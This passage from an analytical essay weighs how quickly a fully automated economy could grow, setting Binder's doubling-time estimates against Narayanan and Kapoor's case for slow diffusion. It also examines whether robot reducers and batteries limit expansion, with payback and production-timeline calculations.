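Binder also finds that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year if it reinvested everything it produced. Binder calculated this from American government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. Allowing for construction delays, output would double in well under two years. Making robots and computer chips ten times as expensive would hardly change the result, because they are a small part of what such an economy produces.

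The reinvestment assumption matters more. If people consumed half the output, Binder's doubling time would be 20 months. Forethought points out that people now consume about 80 per cent of output, and that doublings would take five times as long if this continued. Automation would also start from a small base. Binder expects the whole economy's first doubling to take several years, partly because the machine tools needed to make robots are scarce.

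These calculations start only once AI can do nearly all human work, so they don't predict when growth would begin. They also don't predict better batteries or gears, and they suggest that an enormous expansion could happen without such improvements.

### The case for slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products that use those methods, and people's adoption of the products. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains that, in their account, firms also have to change their processes and governments have to change their laws. Progress depends on what people learn from real use, so these steps are necessary even when a system performs brilliantly in a laboratory. O'Reilly compares the argument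 with electrification, the car and the internet, where the speed of change depended on adoption rather than invention.

Binder replies that AI workers would spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or trains, because they could adapt to existing jobs. Regulation would slow their spread, but any country or American state that allowed them would become much richer than its neighbours. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent, so part of the disagreement is about what AI will be able to do, which can't be settled by evidence about how technologies spread.

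Slow diffusion is a weaker objection for robot parts than for the whole economy, because a robot maker can switch to a better motor without customers having to change their habits. Slow adoption of robots themselves would still matter, because low sales would delay the savings from mass production and give battery companies little reason to design cells for robots.

*How AI Could Slow Scientific Progress* summarises a separate argument by Narayanan and Kapoor that AI could slow science down. Researchers may produce more papers without making more breakthroughs. A materials laboratory could have the same problem. If an AI search supplied so many poor candidates that one in 20 worked instead of one in five, a laboratory testing at its old rate would wait four times as long for each success, giving that stage a speed-up of 0.25.

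Even some researchers who take very fast AI progress seriously expect physical delays. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at OpenAI or Anthropic, say AI might compress years of progress in AI software into months. But they note that better hardware usually depends on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years, and that even superhuman AI may not speed up technology much because experiments, new supply chains and regulation take time.

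### Whether robots need new materials at all

Binder thinks hardware is not the bottleneck, and a simple payback calculation supports this for many jobs. A $30,000 robot that fully replaces a worker paid $30 an hour covers its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work. By the earlier rough estimates, a walking robot's reducers last 1,900 to 7,000 hours, so the robot would pay for itself before they wore out.

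If the robot worked at a third of a person's speed, it would take 3,000 hours to pay for itself, and it might need new leg joints before then. Better software could shorten that time by making the robot faster, or better gears could help it last long enough. The software will probably improve sooner, since a maker can update every robot it has sold.

Wear matters more when a fleet is growing quickly. To double a fleet of a million robots in a year, makers have to build a million more. If the original million also wear out that year, makers have to build two million. Replacing only the joints would take much less material and labour, but it would still use reducers, which are already the part most likely to run short.

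A factory robot that swaps its battery packs can already work almost all the time, so better batteries would add little to the factory's output, whereas building a second robot would double it.

Today's parts are less adequate for robots that work far from a charger, do heavy manual work all day or need skilled hands. Binder suggests avoiding the need for skilled hands by redesigning the work, for example by mounting a tool directly on the robot's arm. That makes sense in a new factory but helps less in a house, or on a police patrol through buildings with stairs and door handles. Even so, a state that needed robots for only a few months could use joints that wear out quickly.

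If a search for a new cell began in December 2026 and achieved all four speed-ups from the start, the cell would reach mass production in about spring 2032. Denain and Rivière think makers could be building 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 if demand surged. Nearly all of those robots would have to use parts already on sale, redesigned versions of them, or cells that companies already make on pilot lines.
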